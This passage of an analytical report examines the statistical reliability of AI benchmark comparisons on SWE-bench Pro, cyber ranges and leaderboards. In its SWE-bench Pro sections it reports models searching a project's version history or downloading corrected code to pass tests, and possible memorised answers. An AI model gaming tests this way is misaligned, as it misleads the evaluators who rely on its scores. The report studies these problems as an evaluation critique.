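Outside evaluators handled the fallback differently, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis kept the answers from Opus 4.8, which took over in about 8% of the tasks in its index, and published a single combined score. Vals AI published scores with and without the fallback answers, as it did on GPQA Diamond. On its overall index, the two scores were almost the same, at 75.14% with those answers and 74.92% without, because relatively few questions triggered the classifiers. ARC Prize, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts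 for 30 days and ARC Prize didn't want to expose its private questions.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, reports separate results for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and those in which Opus 4.8 took part. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%, and 17.6% of the rest. The combined score was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5. These numbers imply that Opus 4.8 took part in about 15% of the scored tasks. Agents' Last Exam also reports that Fable 5 refused 35% of tasks, so the two percentages probably don't count the same thing.

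A combined score is right for customers who will use Fable 5 with its classifiers on, if their work triggers the classifiers about as often as the benchmark does. Customers whose work never involves security would get the unrestricted model's performance, so Mythos 5's 88% is a better guide for them. Comparing the underlying models would require Anthropic to publish which trials fell back and the result of each.

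## Large gaps on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from few code repositories

Claude Mythos 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 21.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The test has 731 public tasks, about eight times as many as Terminal-Bench, and sampling noise can't plausibly explain a lead that large. But the tasks come from only 11 code repositories, so even a lead of more than ten points can be less certain than expected from the number of tasks.

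Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro, which has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, a private held-out set has 858 from 12 others, and a commercial set has 276 from 18 private repositories obtained from startups. As in SWE-bench Verified, a model has to change existing code so that hidden tests pass. The changes are much larger than in Verified, averaging 107 lines across four files, and human experts have added a list of requirements to each task description.

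The scores in Anthropic's June 2026 table are 80.3% for Mythos 5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four appear to come from the public set. OpenAI lists the GPT-5.5 and Gemini scores in a row labelled "Public", and its audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, gives 80.3% as the top result on the 731 public tasks.

### The gaps if every task is independent

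Assuming one trial per task, the standard errors of the four scores are 1.47, 1.71, 1.82 and 1.84 points, in the same order. Anthropic averaged five trials for its own models, so their actual standard errors are somewhat lower.

| Lead | Size | Standard error | Lead in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 over GPT-5.5 | 21.7 points | 2.3 points | 9.3 | below 0.001 |
| Mythos 5 over Opus 4.8 | 11.1 points | 2.3 points | 4.9 | below 0.001 |
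| Opus 4.8 over GPT-5.5 | 10.6 points | 2.5 points | 4.2 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4 points | 2.6 points | 1.7 | 0.09 |

Three of the four leads are significant even without per-task results. The fourth would be significant if the two models' results had a correlation of 0.25, and every pair of models in *Legal Research Bench* had a higher correlation than that.

### Eleven repositories

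These standard errors are suitable for predicting results on more tasks from the same 11 projects. Most readers probably care about other code, and for that purpose the projects are a sample too. A model that handles one project's conventions badly may fail many of that project's tasks.

Deng and colleagues capped each repository at 100 tasks and reported that each usually contributes 50 to 100. *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives exact counts for three repositories: 96 tasks from the automation tool Ansible, 91 from the library catalogue Open Library and 79 from the web browser qutebrowser. If the other eight repositories are equal in size, the average task shares its repository with about 68 others. If results in the same repository have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect (the factor by which grouping raises the variance) is 1 + 68.4 × 0.05, or 4.4, and the standard errors grow by a factor of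 2.1.

| Lead | Clustered standard error | Lead in standard errors | p-value, allowing for 11 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 over GPT-5.5 | 4.9 points | 4.4 | 0.001 |
| Mythos 5 over Opus 4.8 | 4.7 points | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| Opus 4.8 over GPT-5.5 | 5.2 points | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 points | 0.8 | 0.44 |

The last column uses a stricter threshold than the usual 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the standard error is known accurately. An evaluator who clusters by repository has to estimate it from how much 11 repositories differ, and a standard deviation estimated from 11 values is typically off by about 22%. When the estimate is too small, a gap due to chance can look significant. Student's t distribution corrects for this by raising the threshold to 2.23 standard errors for 11 repositories, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. Qiu's experiment showed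 that intervals based on few groups are too narrow without such a correction.

With the stricter threshold, the 95% interval for Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5 runs from about 11 to 33 points. The interval for Opus 4.8's lead runs from −1 to +22, so that lead is not significant, though only narrowly. The stricter threshold roughly allows for uncertainty about the 0.05, which is assumed rather than estimated from these 11 repositories. Anyone confident in the 0.05 could use the ordinary threshold, which gives a p-value of 0.04 for Opus 4.8's lead.

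The exact correlation matters much more for the smaller lead than for the largest one. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 passes the stricter test if the correlation is below about 0.038, which is just above Qiu's median of 0.034 for SWE-bench Verified. Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5 would pass at any correlation up to about 0.24.

### How much repositories affect the gap itself

The launch tables give only overall scores, so the correlation between tasks from the same repository has to be estimated from other data. Deng and colleagues chart success rates by repository for models from 2025. In some repositories every model scored below 10%, while in others some models scored above 50%. Any model that scored above 50% in one repository therefore had a spread of at least 40 points between its best and worst repositories.

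As a crude estimate, the 40-point spread suggests a standard deviation of about 13 points between repositories, because eleven draws from a bell curve typically span about 3.2 standard deviations. With only 66 or so tasks per repository, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. After removing that chance variation, the correlation between tasks in the same repository is roughly 0.07 for a model with an average score near 26%, the highest in that part of the study. The assumed 0.05 is therefore not too pessimistic for a single score, although today's models may vary less between repositories.

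If one repository has unusually hard tasks, both models do badly there, and the gap between their scores may not change. A paired comparison therefore needs to account for correlation between the per-task differences within a repository, which arises if Opus 4.8 tends to beat GPT-5.5 on many tasks from one repository and lose to it on many from another. The unpaired calculation treats the two models' results on each repository as unrelated, which exaggerates the noise when both struggle with the same repositories.

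The repositories where every model scored below 10% are a sign of shared difficulty, which would mostly cancel in the gap between two models' scores. Other results from Deng and colleagues suggest that some of the variation won't cancel. Success rates on JavaScript and TypeScript tasks ranged from near zero to over 30% depending on the model, and the weaker models' success rates varied more across repositories than those of the leading models.

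Removing differences in task difficulty lowered Qiu's correlation for SWE-bench Verified to 0.012, so that value is a reasonable first guess for the correlation in the differences between two models. The next table applies several correlations to Opus 4.8's 10.6-point lead. The paired rows also assume a correlation of 0.45 between the two models' results on the same task, which is the median in *Legal Research Bench*.

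| Comparison | Correlation within repositories | Standard error of the gap | p-value, allowing for 11 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.07 | 6.0 points | 0.11 |
| Unpaired | 0.05 | 5.2 points | 0.07 |
| Unpaired | 0.034 | 4.6 points | 0.04 |
| Paired | 0.05 | 3.9 points | 0.02 |
| Paired | 0.012 | 2.5 points | 0.002 |

Opus 4.8's lead would probably be significant if both developers released their per-task results. In the last row, pairing lowers the standard error by almost exactly as much as clustering raises it, so it is the same 2.5 points as in the simplest calculation. The lead would lose significance only if the correlation of the differences exceeded about 0.08. A correlation that high is possible because SWE-bench Pro covers four languages, while SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, and two models may have different strengths in each language.

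Even a count of the repositories in which Opus 4.8 scored higher would help. If it scored higher in 10 of the 11, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.07 for 9 of the 11.

The necessary data exist for some older models. nilenso's *Reference Tables* analyse full logs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 730 of the tasks, of which the models solved 319 and 265 respectively. The 7.4-point gap is 2.9 standard errors if the tasks are treated as independent, but 1.4 in the unpaired clustered calculation. The task names in the logs include the repository, so anyone with the files could calculate how correlated the differences between the two models' results are within repositories, and replace the guess of 0.012, at least for that pair.

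### More repositories instead of more tasks

With a correlation of 0.05 between results on tasks from the same repository, the 731 public tasks give about as much information about performance on new repositories as 165 independent tasks would. Adding tasks from the same 11 repositories could never raise that number above 220 (11/0.05).

DeepSWE, a rival benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks from 91 repositories, according to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026). Few of these tasks share a repository, so clustering hardly matters, and they provide about as much information as 112 independent tasks. For questions about unfamiliar code, DeepSWE therefore provides about two thirds as much information as SWE-bench Pro with less than a sixth as many tasks.

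If the repositories within each set are of similar size, all 1,865 tasks of SWE-bench Pro would provide about as much information as 460 independent tasks. If Opus 4.8 kept its 10.6-point lead on the full benchmark, that would be about 3.4 standard errors even in the unpaired clustered calculation. The two private sets exist partly to check whether public-set results hold on other repositories, and Scale AI publishes results for the commercial one. In the original paper, GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by 3.2 points on the public set, in runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task, but trailed it by 2.1 points on the commercial set. Neither gap is statistically significant even if the tasks are treated as independent, so the change of order may well be due to chance.

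### Harnesses and spending limits

A significance test can't rule out that a 20-point gap comes from something other than the models.

Changing the limits on a run can erase a statistically significant lead. With the cap of 50 turns and $2, GPT-5 scored 25.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6%, a lead of 8.3 points, or 3.9 standard errors if the tasks are independent. In the paper's main results, which list no cost cap, GPT-5 scored 41.8% and Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the same tasks.

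Changing the harness can also reverse a ranking. OpenAI reported 57.7% for GPT-5.4, 4.3 points above the 53.4% Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tested both models in a common harness, Terminus-2, which gives them only a command line. There, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, a 6.2-point lead for Opus 4.6 (p = 0.02, treating tasks as independent). The 10.5-point swing is about as large as Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5.

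OpenAI's models score higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. CAIS found a difference of about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and up to 25 for GPT-5, which is more than Mythos 5's lead. The choice of harness probably doesn't explain that lead, though, because OpenAI had a strong incentive to choose a setup that suited GPT-5.5. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, the model scored 54.7%, three points below OpenAI's figure. If the newer models behave like the older ones, running them all in Terminus-2 would widen the Claude models' leads.

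### Memorised solutions

Deng and colleagues tried to keep the tasks out of training data by choosing public repositories with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. They expected the legal risk to deter developers from training on it. Anthropic still found some signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5.

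Anthropic used a Claude model to compare every generated solution with the original solution and estimate the probability that it had been memorised. Anthropic told the Claude model to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second check searched for long comments copied word for word. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic marked the whole task as suspect. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench variants.

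Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points when tasks suspected of being memorised were removed. On SWE-bench Pro that lead was 24.4 points, so at least about 21 points would be left. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, and also cites gains on internal tests that aren't in any training data. The evidence for that comparison is fairly good, though it includes a hint of memorisation. Adding the suspect tasks back lowered the older models' scores but not Mythos Preview's, which Anthropic says is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones.

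The analysis covers only Claude models, and Anthropic refers back to it for Mythos 5 without giving new figures. It therefore doesn't measure how much memorisation contributes to Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5. In an extreme case, 15% of the tasks would be suspect, and Mythos 5 would have passed all of them from memory while GPT-5.5 failed them all. On the other 621 tasks, Mythos 5 would then have scored 76.8% and GPT-5.5 68.9%. The lead would fall to 7.9 points, which is 3.1 standard errors if the tasks are independent, but only about 1.6 with clustering.

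The true gap is probably much closer to the published one, because GPT-5.5 surely passed some of those tasks and may have memorised some too. A screen can also miss memorised solutions that a model rewrites in its own style. *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an outside analysis, finds Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, versus a month or two on many other good benchmarks, and names memorisation as a possible concern.

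### Solutions the model can look up

A model can sometimes find the fix during the test, even if it hasn't memorized it. CAIS reports that the original SWE-agent harness leaves the project's full version history in place, so a model can search it for the later commit that solved the problem. With internet access, a model can also download the corrected code. CAIS published examples of models doing both. In its own runs, CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but it warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the fix.

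*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes a similar change to the official test environment. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In its system card's section on SWE-bench, Anthropic doesn't say whether it removed the history for Mythos 5. If one developer removed it and another didn't, the gap between their models would be biased.

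DeepSWE avoids both problems more directly, because its tasks are new and their solutions were never added to the public projects. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 came first on DeepSWE, although it trails Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. This gives reason to doubt that the Claude models' lead on SWE-bench Pro extends to all coding work. It is weak evidence about memorisation, because DeepSWE's tasks also differ from SWE-bench Pro's in length and language. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so the unpaired standard error of a gap between two mid-range scores is about 6.6 points.

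### Broken tasks that models pass anyway

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation on 8 July (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). By then its best published score was far behind Anthropic's, so it had a stake in the result, but it described its method in some detail. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and panels of five engineers per task judged 249 broken.

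Some of these tasks are too easy to pass because their tests check too little. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in that category, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks) there. Most of the others have tests that require details missing from the description, or descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour.

Mythos 5's score of 80.3% amounts to about 587 passed tasks. The agents counted 531 sound tasks, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Even if 30 of those had tests that were too lenient, at least 26 remain on which a correct solution should often have failed. The engineers' figures raise that minimum to 36. These passes account for 4 to 5 points of Mythos 5's score and could be explained by memorised or copied solutions, good guesses about what the tests require, or reviewers who were too quick to call a task broken. GPT-5.5 passed about 428 tasks,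 fewer than the number of sound ones, so the same calculation gives no minimum for it.

Scores have kept rising since the audit. The software company Morph lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in a collection of developer-reported results. If that score is also from the public set, the model passed at least 126 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's researchers judged broken.

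## Cyber capability tests with very few tasks or different tasks

Tests of hacking ability often have far fewer tasks than SWE-bench Pro. Cybench has 40, CyScenarioBench has had 10 or 11, and a prominent result from the UK AI Security Institute comes from a single simulated network. Developers use such tests to compare models and to decide whether a model needs special safeguards, and a confidence interval means something different for each use.

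CyberGym is a larger cyber test, with 1,507 tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model scored 83% with one trial per task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65%. Mythos Preview's 16-point lead over Opus 4.6 is about 10 standard errors. Opus 4.6's 2-point lead over Sonnet 4.6 has a standard error of 1.7 points and a p-value of 0.25, so even 1,507 tasks are too few to distinguish it from sampling noise without per-task results.

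### Cybench, with 35 or 40 challenges

Cybench takes its 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. Anthropic ran only 35 of them because of infrastructure limits. Mythos Preview passed all 35 in each of ten trials, for a score of 100%.

The five omitted challenges are 12.5% of the benchmark, compared with the 4.6% that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview's score on the full set could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%. Suppose a rival developer ran all 40 challenges and reported 36 passes, or 90%. The table gives Mythos Preview's lead for each way of handling the omitted challenges, with p-values from Fisher's exact test. The last column gives the highest rival score that would be significantly below Mythos Preview's.

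| Treatment of the five challenges | Mythos Preview | Lead over a rival at 90% | p-value | Rival significantly behind at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 35 of 35 | +10.0 points | 0.12 | 85% or lower |
| Counted as failures | 35 of 40 | −2.5 points | 1.00 | 65% or lower |
| Counted as passes | 40 of 40 | +10.0 points | 0.12 | 85% or lower |

If the rival scored between 67.5% and 85%, whether the gap exceeds sampling noise would depend on how Mythos Preview would have done on the five challenges that were left out. It would probably have passed most of them, since it passed all the others. But challenges that are awkward to set up may also be harder to solve, and the card doesn't name the five, so the rival's score can't be recalculated without them.

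Cybench scores in older Claude system cards may also be too low. Anthropic found that its grading had marked some successful submissions as wrong, and it warns that the corrected scores may not match the ones it published earlier.

The table counts each challenge once, although Mythos Preview had 350 trials, because all ten trials of every challenge had the same outcome.

Even separate tasks may provide less information than their number suggests. In another test in the same card, Anthropic ran 250 trials of the model in the Firefox browser, five from each of 50 different starting points. Almost every successful trial relied on the same two bugs. A standard error based on 250 trials, or even on 50 starting points, would be much too small for a claim about other software. Anthropic then removed the two bugs and reran the test, and Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than before.

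### CyScenarioBench and changing sets of tasks

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, runs CyScenarioBench. Each scenario is a long, multi-stage operation on a simulated network. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company builds the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private so that models can't have memorised them. Because the scenarios are private, outsiders can't check which ones a score is based on.

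The set of scenarios has changed between Irregular's own reports. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives this 26-point difference a p-value of 0.31, but even a tiny p-value wouldn't show that GPT-6 Astra was better, because its scenarios may have been easier.

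When two laboratories run different tasks, the gap between their published scores has two parts. If model A ran on set 1 and model B on set 2, then:

published gap = (A on set 1 − B on set 1) + (B on set 1 − B on set 2)

The first part is the comparison readers want, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two sets for model B. If both sets were random draws from the same pool, the second part would average zero, and the unpaired standard error would account for its variation. If people chose or revised the sets, the second part is an unknown bias, which more trials or more tasks chosen in the same way won't reduce.

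Irregular's results on FrontierCyber, a larger suite that groups tasks by predicted difficulty, show how large such a bias could be. GPT-6 Astra passed 63% of the Easy challenges and 30% of the Medium ones. If one laboratory ran only the Easy challenges and another only the Medium ones, their scores for the same model would differ by 33 points.

Actual changes to the suite have had a smaller effect. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (9.6%) in Irregular's first report and 34 of 226 (15.0%) in the second. Irregular compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on the same 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38.1%), a lead of 23.0 points, or 5.7 standard errors. Using GPT-5.6 Sol's score from the first report instead would give a lead of 28.4 points.

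A shared set removes this bias, but ten scenarios are still very few. In the second report, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on CyScenarioBench is 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models ran the same ten scenarios, the unpaired standard error of the gap is at most 21 points, and the 32-point lead has a p-value of about 0.13. With Student's t threshold for ten scenarios (2.26 standard errors), the lead would be significant only if the two models' results correlated above about 0.55.

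Counting the scenarios a model solved "at least once" makes the score depend on the number of attempts too. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten. This measure can also rank models differently from their average success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 of Irregular's shorter "Atomic" challenges at least once in the first report, while GPT-6 Astra solved 20 in the second. But GPT-6 Astra had the higher average success rate in all three categories, though by only one point in one of them.

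Laboratories that ran different tasks could compare their models on any tasks they share. If they share none, each could run the same third model on its own set and use that model's two scores to estimate the difference in difficulty. But this works only if the difference is about the same for every model. It would not be for FrontierCyber's Easy and Medium challenges, since GPT-6 Astra scored 33 points higher on Easy than on Medium and GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower.

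### Repeated runs on one network

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

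*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026), which gives no run count for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had only two runs and failed both, while the other model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. There are 91 ways to choose which two of the 14 runs failed, and only one gives both failures to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the p-value in Fisher's test is 1/91, or 0.011. When both models have the same number of runs, the opposite result is equally extreme, so the p-value doubles. For example, 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 gives 0.10, and 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 gives 0.008.

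| Runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, all failures | Against GPT-6.2 Astra (12 of 12) | Against GPT-6 Astra (11 of 11) | Against GPT-6 Astra if the stopped run counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 12 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Two failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol are enough to make the difference significant in every column, and all the reports describe more than one failed run. Both Astra models are therefore almost certainly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy under the institute's settings.

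For a claim about networks in general, however, the sample size is one. More runs don't reduce the variation between networks, and nobody can estimate that variation from a single network. If Zero Energy were a random draw from some population of networks, solving it would show, with 95% confidence, only that the model can solve at least 5% of them.

The institute could have spread the same 12 runs per model across six networks, with two on each. If GPT-6.2 Astra had solved all six and GPT-5.6 Sol none, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.03 for the difference between the models on networks of that kind. The obstacle is the work needed to build the networks, since Zero Energy alone took five months to design, build and secure.

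The network also differs from real ones in ways that affect every run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that it is smaller than most corporate networks and had no security team watching it. A setup error gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, and the institute had also switched off their cyber safeguards.

Gaps on the institute's earlier ranges were less clear. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Fisher's test gives this 30-point gap a p-value of 0.37.

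The original Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute ranked Opus 4.6 next, though it completed the range in none of its 10 attempts. The difference between the two has a p-value of 0.21. The evidence of a gap is stronger when the older models are grouped together. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and three others had no full successes in a combined 35 runs at the largest token budget (the limit on how much text a model may process). Comparing 3 of 10 with 0 of 35 gives a p-value of 0.008.

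The institute also counted completed steps, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Counting steps can reveal differences between unfinished runs that a count of full successes would not show. But the steps form a chain, so ten runs of 32 steps do not provide 320 independent results.

### What zero successes can rule out

A score of zero doesn't mean that a model can never succeed. If its true chance of success per run is p, it fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that remains compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

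upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 runs on Zero Energy, for example, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

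The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a model that never fails. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes imply a success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy. Mythos Preview's perfect Cybench score over 350 trials implies an average failure rate below 0.9% on those 35 challenges. For new challenges of the same kind, the sample size is 35 challenges rather than 350 trials, so the bound rises to 8%. That bound is probably too low for challenges from other competitions, because all 35 come from only four.

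Readers can sometimes calculate a bound even when the number of tasks is missing. Neither OpenAI model solved any of FrontierCyber's most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. If the percentages for the other groups are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol passed at most 17% of any group. Its 34 passes then required at least about 200 challenges (34/0.17), which leaves at most about 26 Elite ones. Zero successes in 26 is compatible with a success rate of up to 11% on similar challenges, and the rate could be even higher if there were fewer Elite challenges.

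These bounds apply only to the setup the evaluator used. According to Thesis9, the institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and says its results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". Anthropic makes a similar point about external cyber tests of Mythos Preview, whose performance was still improving when it reached the token limit. Someone with a larger budget could therefore exceed an upper bound calculated from failed test runs.

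### Danger thresholds

Developers also compare cyber results with thresholds at which they require stronger safeguards, regardless of how a model ranks against others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High capability in cybersecurity, including the small, cheap one.

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it succeeds in more than 50% of runs on a cyber range, and the model succeeds in 3 of 10. The estimate of 30% is below the threshold, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is 61%, so the developer can't rule out that the model's true success rate is above 50%.

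A test of whether one model leads another starts with the assumption that they are equal. Similarly, a developer could assume that a model is below the threshold unless the test shows otherwise, which would take at least 9 successes in 10. A developer who assumed the model was above the threshold would need to see at most one success to conclude otherwise. With 2 to 8 successes, the developer couldn't reject either assumption, so the decision would depend on which one they started with.

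One reason to start from the cautious assumption is that missing a real capability can do more harm than a false alarm. A developer that misses one may release a dangerous model without adequate protection, and the harm may be impossible to undo. After a false alarm, it can relax the safeguards. If a miss would be 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. OpenAI applied a similarly cautious standard before releasing Astra. It scaled up safeguard testing because, given preliminary results, it "cannot rule out" its highest level, Critical.

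False alarms still do harm, because restrictions also keep useful models from people who defend networks. When a test has only five or ten runs, a developer can rule out very little, so a strict version of this rule would flag almost every model. The best remedy is to run the test more times. About 30 failures in a row rule out a 10% success rate in the tested setup, and about 300 rule out 1%.

This arithmetic requires a numerical threshold, and OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't specify a success rate. A model qualifies if, for instance, it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises the same problem with one of Anthropic's biology thresholds. Mowshowitz agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2 didn't reach it, but asks what higher number would have counted.

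For a threshold defined by what a model can do, results from one network can be quite strong evidence. The 12 successes on Zero Energy show that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out such an attack, at least without a security team watching, though they don't establish how often it would succeed elsewhere. The institute says that its result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets. That doesn't contradict the institute's result, because the targets were different and Irregular's test, with at most 26 Elite challenges, could easily have missed a low success rate.

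## Indices and leaderboards that publish their intervals

Some outside evaluators publish an interval with each score, so readers don't have to estimate the noise from task counts. But to interpret the interval, readers need to know its confidence level and which kinds of noise it includes, and evaluators often don't state these.

### Bars without a clear label

Epoch AI's charts of single benchmarks show what it calls a "confidence interval", but the bars extend only one standard error each way, about half as far as a 95% interval. Epoch AI also reports a score of 0.55 ± 0.03 from 16 runs of one model. If the ± also means one standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.61, rather than from 0.52 to 0.58.

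Confusing standard-error bars with 95% intervals matters most when a reader compares two bars. Suppose two models' scores are 6 points apart and each has a bar of ± 3 points, so the bars just touch. If the bars are 95% intervals, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 points and the p-value is 0.006. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* gives the same p-value for touching intervals. If the bars instead show one standard error, the chart looks identical, but the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points and the p-value is 0.16. The scores would then have to be 8.3 points apart to differ significantly, leaving 2.3 points between the bars.

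The same article lists several unclear labels. Scale AI prints a ± without explanation, and its full leaderboard calls the figure a "range". Anthropic labelled some recent error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without giving a confidence level. Resampling within problems redraws the attempts at each problem but keeps the problems fixed, so these error bars include noise from the attempts but not from the choice of problems.

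Readers can sometimes work out what an unlabelled error bar means from the number of tasks. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0% ± 4.1 over four runs on APEX-Agents, a 480-task test of professional work. Unless Mercor adjusted for strongly related tasks, the standard error can't be more than √(0.45 × 0.55 / 480), or 2.3 points, so the ± 4.1 is probably a 95% interval. A 95% interval that covered only the noise between repeated runs would extend at most 2.2 points each way, so Mercor's bars very likely also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

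The length of the bar also implies that only about a fifth of the variance is within tasks. This fits Mercor's report that Fable 5 solved 246 tasks (51%) at least once in four runs, barely more than its average of 45%. The model must therefore have passed or failed most tasks consistently.

### Overlapping intervals

Many readers assume that two models are tied if their 95% intervals overlap. That rule is too strict. If the intervals extend h(A) and h(B) points each way, an unpaired gap is significant when:

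gap > √( h(A)² + h(B)² )

If two models' scores have independent errors, the gap between them is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds √(h(A)² + h(B)²), where h is the half-width of a model's 95% interval, or 1.96 standard errors. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds h(A) + h(B), which is always larger. For two intervals of equal length, the gap has to exceed 1.41h to be significant but 2h for the intervals to separate. They can therefore overlap by up to 29% of their length when the difference is significant.

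Mercor publishes intervals with its APEX-Agents scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% ± 3.9, Fable 5 45.0% ± 4.1, Claude Opus 4.8 42.5% ± 4.0 and GPT-5.5 38.4% ± 3.9. The intervals overlap for every pair except Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5.

| Lead | Gap | Bars separate at | Significant from | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash over Fable 5 | 4.6 points | 8.0 | 5.7 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash over Opus 4.8 | 7.1 points | 7.9 | 5.6 | 0.01 |
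| Gemini 3.5 Flash over GPT-5.5 | 11.2 points | 7.8 | 5.5 | below 0.001 |
| Fable 5 over Opus 4.8 | 2.5 points | 8.1 | 5.7 | 0.39 |
| Fable 5 over GPT-5.5 | 6.6 points | 8.0 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| Opus 4.8 over GPT-5.5 | 4.1 points | 7.9 | 5.6 | 0.15 |

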